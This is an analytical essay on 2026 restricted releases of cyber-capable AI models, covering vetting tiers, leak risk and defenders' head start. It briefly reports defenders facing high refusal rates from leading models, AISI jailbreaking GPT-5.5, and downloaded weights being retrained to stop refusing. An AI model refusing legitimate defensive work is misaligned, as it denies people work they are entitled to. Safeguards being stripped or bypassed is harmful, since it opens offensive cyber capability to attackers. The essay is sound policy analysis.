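OpenAI admitted more people from the start. In April it planned to open its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them. By May the programme had two levels above ordinary access. Verified defenders got GPT-5.5 with looser filters, and a smaller group protecting critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI trained the latter mainly to refuse less and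 did not intend it to be much more capable, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

In August OpenAI introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. Blue gives defenders the general model without the surrounding filters, and Red gives them models trained for security work.

| Start (2026) | What was restricted | Who got it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
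| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Mythos 5 replaced it in June |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted defenders | GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure | GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August |
| June | GPT-5.6 Sol, the whole model | Customers the Trump administration approved | General release by 10 August at the latest |
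| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red customers | GPT-6 Cyber followed in November |
| September | The advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra | A small group of testers | The public got the rest of the model |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers | OpenAI planned to admit the rest of the tier within weeks |

Sol differed from the other releases because the government approved the customers and the restriction covered everything the model could do, including work unrelated to security. The restriction lasted ten weeks at most.

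Access has mostly widened since October. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program and opened three tiers to applicants. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems the tester has permission to attack. Specialized Access is for organisations that test power grids, flight systems and similar systems, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

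All three tiers include Mythos models. An independent researcher with a paid account, a passport and a description of their security work can now apply to use a class of model that only about 50 organisations could use in April. The tiers differ more than their names suggest, though, and the filters on that researcher's version are much tighter.

### What each tier unlocks

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated multi-stage attacks, with five tries at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) report the results. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a slightly different measure, the share of advanced cybersecurity requests that a model would complete.

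| Access | Anthropic: attacks completed | OpenAI: requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 0 of 50 | 1.5% |
| First vetted tier (Defense, Blue) | 4 of 50 | 2.0% |
| Second vetted tier (Red Team, Red) | 34 of 50 | 95.0% |

The jump comes almost entirely at one point. With no safeguards at all, Opus 5.5 succeeds 67.6% of the time, so Red Team Access gives a user essentially everything the model can do on this test, while Defense Access gives about an eighth of it. (OpenAI's last figure comes from GPT-5.6-Cyber, and the other two from GPT-5.6 Sol, so that column compares models as well as permissions.)

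Moving 1,000 organisations from public access to the first tier might therefore add less risk than moving 100 from the first tier to the second. However, both tests measure how the safeguards handle requests, and there is no indication that anyone tried to get round the safeguards. A skilled user of the first tier might manage considerably more than four attacks in 50.

### Why the number of users is a poor measure

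Suppose 100,000 people want a model's full cyber functions. A hundred of them intend harm, and ten of those belong to well-funded groups that would cause 90% of the harm. The developer admits only 1,000 people. Vetting keeps out every ordinary criminal, but five people from the well-funded groups set up convincing security firms and get in. Access falls by 99%, but harm falls by only 55%, and all but 95 of the 99,000 people excluded are harmless.

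If the developer now admits another 19,000 honest applicants, access rises twentyfold and harm does not change at all.

This is roughly the bet behind OpenAI's wider programme. It succeeds only if vetting can recognise bad intentions, but most of the evidence the programmes ask for shows skill, which attackers can also have. To get Red Team Access, for example, a testing firm may show that it has been credited with finding a software flaw or that it holds a recognised accreditation. Anthropic also requires background checks on staff, prior authorisation for every in-house test and, for nearly everyone, data retention so that it can monitor use. These requirements bear more directly on intent. But a state intelligence service can invent a firm with a clean record, and it may not need to, because it could have capable models of its own. Even successfully excluding that kind of attacker might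 therefore remove very little risk.

Rejected applicants can try again after seven days. If each false application had a 5% chance of approval, someone who reapplied weekly for a year would have a 93% chance of getting in. Reviewers presumably remember earlier applications, so the tries aren't independent and the true figure is lower. Developers would still benefit from counting how many people succeed on a second or third application.

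### Leaks

Honest organisations can also lose control of their access. An employee might misuse it, or an intruder might steal a password. Suppose each organisation has a 0.5% chance per year of such a leak, independently of the others. With n organisations, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

| Organisations | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Expected leaks | Chance of a leak if the number is halved |
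|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18% | 0.2 | 10% |
| 200 | 63% | 1 | 39% |
| 4,000 | over 99.9% | 20 | over 99.9% |

Halving the number of organisations with access nearly halves the chance of at least one leak in a small programme, but barely changes it in a large one. That matters if the first leak does all the damage. It matters less for Glasswing, because partners use the model through Anthropic's servers or a cloud provider's and never hold the parameters. A leak would expose an account, which the developer can close. If each leaked account leads to a similar amount of harm, going from 4,000 organisations to 2,000 cuts the expected number of leaks from 20 to ten and halves the expected harm.

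How long leaks last then matters as much as how many there are. An intruder who goes unnoticed for a year has access for 52 times as long as one who loses it after a week, so shortening leaks from a year to a week reduces exposure about as much as admitting only one organisation in fifty. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it stops accepting long-lived keys from them. OpenAI by default accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Anthropic also lets an organisation enrol at most 75 people for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. If every user is equally risky and a firm with 75 users has a 0.5% chance of a leak, a firm with 1,000 users has a chance of about 6.5%.

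Nobody has measured the 0.5% annual chance of a leak at each organisation, and the one known case suggests it may be too low. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of people had used Mythos Preview without permission, through an outside vendor's systems. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating. The report did not establish that anyone had carried out an attack with the model or copied its parameters. With 50 organisations, a 0.5% annual rate would have made the chance of a leak in the first month about 2%. Anthropic may have been unlucky, but a likelier explanation is that a count of customers leaves out the vendors and contractors who can also reach the model.

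### The case for defenders first

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had proposed this kind of release a year earlier in *Asymmetry by Design*, which calls the idea differential access. A developer can promote wide use of capabilities that mostly help defence, manage access to those that help both sides, or deny access to the most dangerous ones by default while looking for ways to give defenders an advantage. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* classes Glasswing as a differential access programme.

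The argument depends on defenders gaining a lasting advantage when they find software flaws first, because a flaw they fix is gone for every attacker. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July, or about a thousand a day, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source code by October. The companies rated more than 33,000 of the total critical or high in severity. These figures are rough because they come from surveys of some of the partners, who sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic thinks the figures are too low.

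People disagree about whether 200 organisations are enough. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks says that access for so few "barely moves the needle for the industry". Anthropic itself expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, about a thousand times the number of partners.

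But the number of defenders is a poor measure of benefit, just as the number of users is a poor measure of risk. When a browser maker fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. Anthropic picked partners largely on this basis, and estimates that a major attack on most of the June group could affect more than 100 million people. Boehm's objection is much stronger for problems that no supplier can fix, such as a badly configured network at a local hospital. The hospital has to find those problems itself, and it was unlikely to be among the first 200 partners given access.

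Security firms without access also lose commercially, because they can't offer clients what a rival with access can. Axios calls the developers kingmakers for that reason. Defenders with some access had complaints as well. Many were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed Anthropic's handling of Mythos as marketing based on fear. Within weeks, OpenAI was reserving GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. The reversal suggests that OpenAI found the reasons for restriction hard to dismiss once it had a comparable model to sell. Altman may still have been right about Anthropic's motives, since a restricted release can be both good publicity and a sensible precaution.

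Developers have tried to help smaller defenders partly with money. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. In August, Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Cost is a barrier. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel with GPT-6 Cyber covered 948 potential flaws and cost $1.2 million, or nearly $1,300 per potential flaw, The Vanguard USA reports.

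The other way is to sell the model's findings without giving customers direct access to the model. Business customers of Claude can have Mythos 5.2 scan their code and suggest repairs even if they have not joined the verification programme, according to Help Net Security. They get a list of flaws but can't tell the model to attack anything. This looks like the most promising answer to the complaint about exclusion, because it limits what people can do with the model rather than who can use it. It still carries some risk, since an attacker could presumably submit someone else's open-source code and get the same list.

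Giving a few firms a head start protects others only if those firms can share what they learn. According to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, Anthropic at first restricted how partners could share their findings, then relaxed the rules after critics argued that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about an urgent danger.

### How long the lead lasts

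A restricted release is best understood as a delay, because vetting one model's users does not stop other developers from catching up. The delay lasts until attackers can freely use a comparable model.

Rivals can catch up quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 tested close behind Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, but its release ended the delay for anyone who could jailbreak it, as AISI's experts did.

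Open-weight models take longer and have no dependable safeguards. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that they trail the best closed models by about four months. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Counted from 7 April, that range would put an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview between early August and early November. Any one model could arrive earlier or later than the average lag implies, and a model that matches another on tests may be less useful in a real attack. Anthropic had expected a longer gap. In June it thought many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards.

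A company that restricts its model for a year may delay attackers by only a few months if they switch to something else. For the rest of the year, the restriction still burdens legitimate users but doesn't protect anyone from the attackers who have switched.

### When delay prevents harm

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Defenders get it first and fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each day. Attackers get something equally good when the defenders' lead ends. The table gives the number of flaws still open on that day.

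| Time to fix half the remaining flaws | 60-day lead | 120-day lead | 210-day lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 250 | 63 | 8 |
| 120 days | 707 | 500 | 297 |
| 2 years | 945 | 892 | 819 |

Without a lead, attackers would find all 1,000 flaws open. If harm depends on how many flaws are open and how long attackers can exploit them, the share of harm a lead prevents equals the share of flaws defenders fix during it. A four-month lead then prevents 94% of the harm from these flaws when defenders are fast. When they are slow, it prevents 11% and mostly postpones the attacks.

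Halving the lead can reduce the harm prevented by less than half. With fast repairs, a 60-day lead still prevents 80% as much harm as a 120-day lead, because defenders fix most of the flaws early. With slow repairs, it prevents about half as much, in proportion to the shorter lead.

Real repairs don't start on the first day, however. Someone has to confirm the flaw, report it to whoever maintains the software, write a fix and get users to install it. If this takes at least 90 days, a 120-day lead leaves only 30 days in which fixes take effect, and 500 flaws remain even at the fastest rate in the table. Halving the lead to 60 days would then remove the whole benefit, which is a threshold effect.

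The threshold is a serious possibility, since Anthropic says that checking, reporting and patching flaws is now the bottleneck. A thousand new findings a day would strain any repair system, and defenders near the limit of their capacity fall behind quickly. Accounts differ on how many of the flaws GPT-6 Cyber found have been patched. The Vanguard USA, relaying CyberScoop, reports that the software's owners had patched all the flaws OpenAI announced. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) mentions fixes for many of the Firefox flaws. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, which puts anyone who updates late at risk.

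Each new model also finds flaws that earlier ones missed. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, whose team has used successive Claude models on Firefox all year, says that every round has left fewer and subtler bugs, but that Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results on measures of discovery. One restricted release therefore can't make software permanently safe, but a series of them could keep attackers' models four to seven months behind defenders'. That lead would help a lot if defenders repaired most flaws within that time, but very little if they took two years.

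Biology has no equivalent of a patch that protects every user at once, so a delay helps in more limited ways. Governments could use the time to make DNA screening compulsory or stockpile treatments. Even if they did nothing, the delay would avoid the added harm for that period. By Righetti's median estimates, AI without safeguards adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, so a six-month delay would avoid about 6,000. It would avoid fewer if some attackers waited and then carried out their plans.

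### After the parameters are public

A developer can enforce fallbacks, filters, bans and usage caps only on a model it hosts. Someone who downloads a copy can run it without these controls and train it further until it stops refusing requests. If the developer withdraws the model, existing copies keep working, and their owners can pass them on.

For this reason, proposals for open release usually work in stages, as in Brammer's seven levels and the three tiers of *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model*. A developer can later narrow a trusted access programme or close a hosted model to the public, but it cannot withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded.

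Letting approved researchers download the parameters as an intermediate stage protects less than it appears to. The leak table applies in its harsh form, because one leaked copy can supply everyone. If 4,000 recipients each have a 0.5% chance of leaking the parameters within a year, the parameters are practically certain to be public by the end of it. Meta tried this in February 2023 with LLaMA, a language model whose parameters it sent to researchers who applied. The Verge reported that someone posted them online about a week later.

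A more robust approach is for the developer to keep the model on its own servers until defenders have fixed most of the flaws it can find, and then publish the parameters. In the example with a 30-day repair time, seven months would be ample. With a two-year repair time, fixing nine tenths of the flaws would take more than six years, and another company would almost certainly have published an equivalent model by then. A developer could also remove the dangerous abilities before publishing, perhaps with the modular training method that isolates fields such as cybersecurity inside a model. Whoever downloads the model could try to train the missing abilities back in, and the more that costs, the more time the removal gives defenders.

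### A restriction on drug ingredients

In at least one well-measured case, a restriction worked and then wore off. In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that seem to have supplied more than half of the precursors (chemical ingredients) used nationally to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia tracked the effects in *The War on Drugs* (2009).

The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Removing about half the supply of ingredients reduced these measures of harm roughly in proportion. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in violent or property crime.

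Then supply recovered. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests had nearly returned to theirs after eighteen months. If the 50% fall in admissions shrank steadily over that period, the restriction prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. That is a real gain from a single operation, but far smaller than anyone would have expected from the first few months.

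A restriction on AI could end more abruptly than the restrictions on methamphetamine ingredients did, but the time it provides can be more useful. The effect on methamphetamine faded gradually because new suppliers of ingredients had to produce and smuggle something physical, whereas a capable open-weight model can reach everyone on the day of its release. Software maintainers with a few months' lead can repair the flaws that attackers would have used, while nothing that happened during those eighteen months made methamphetamine any less harmful once it was available again.
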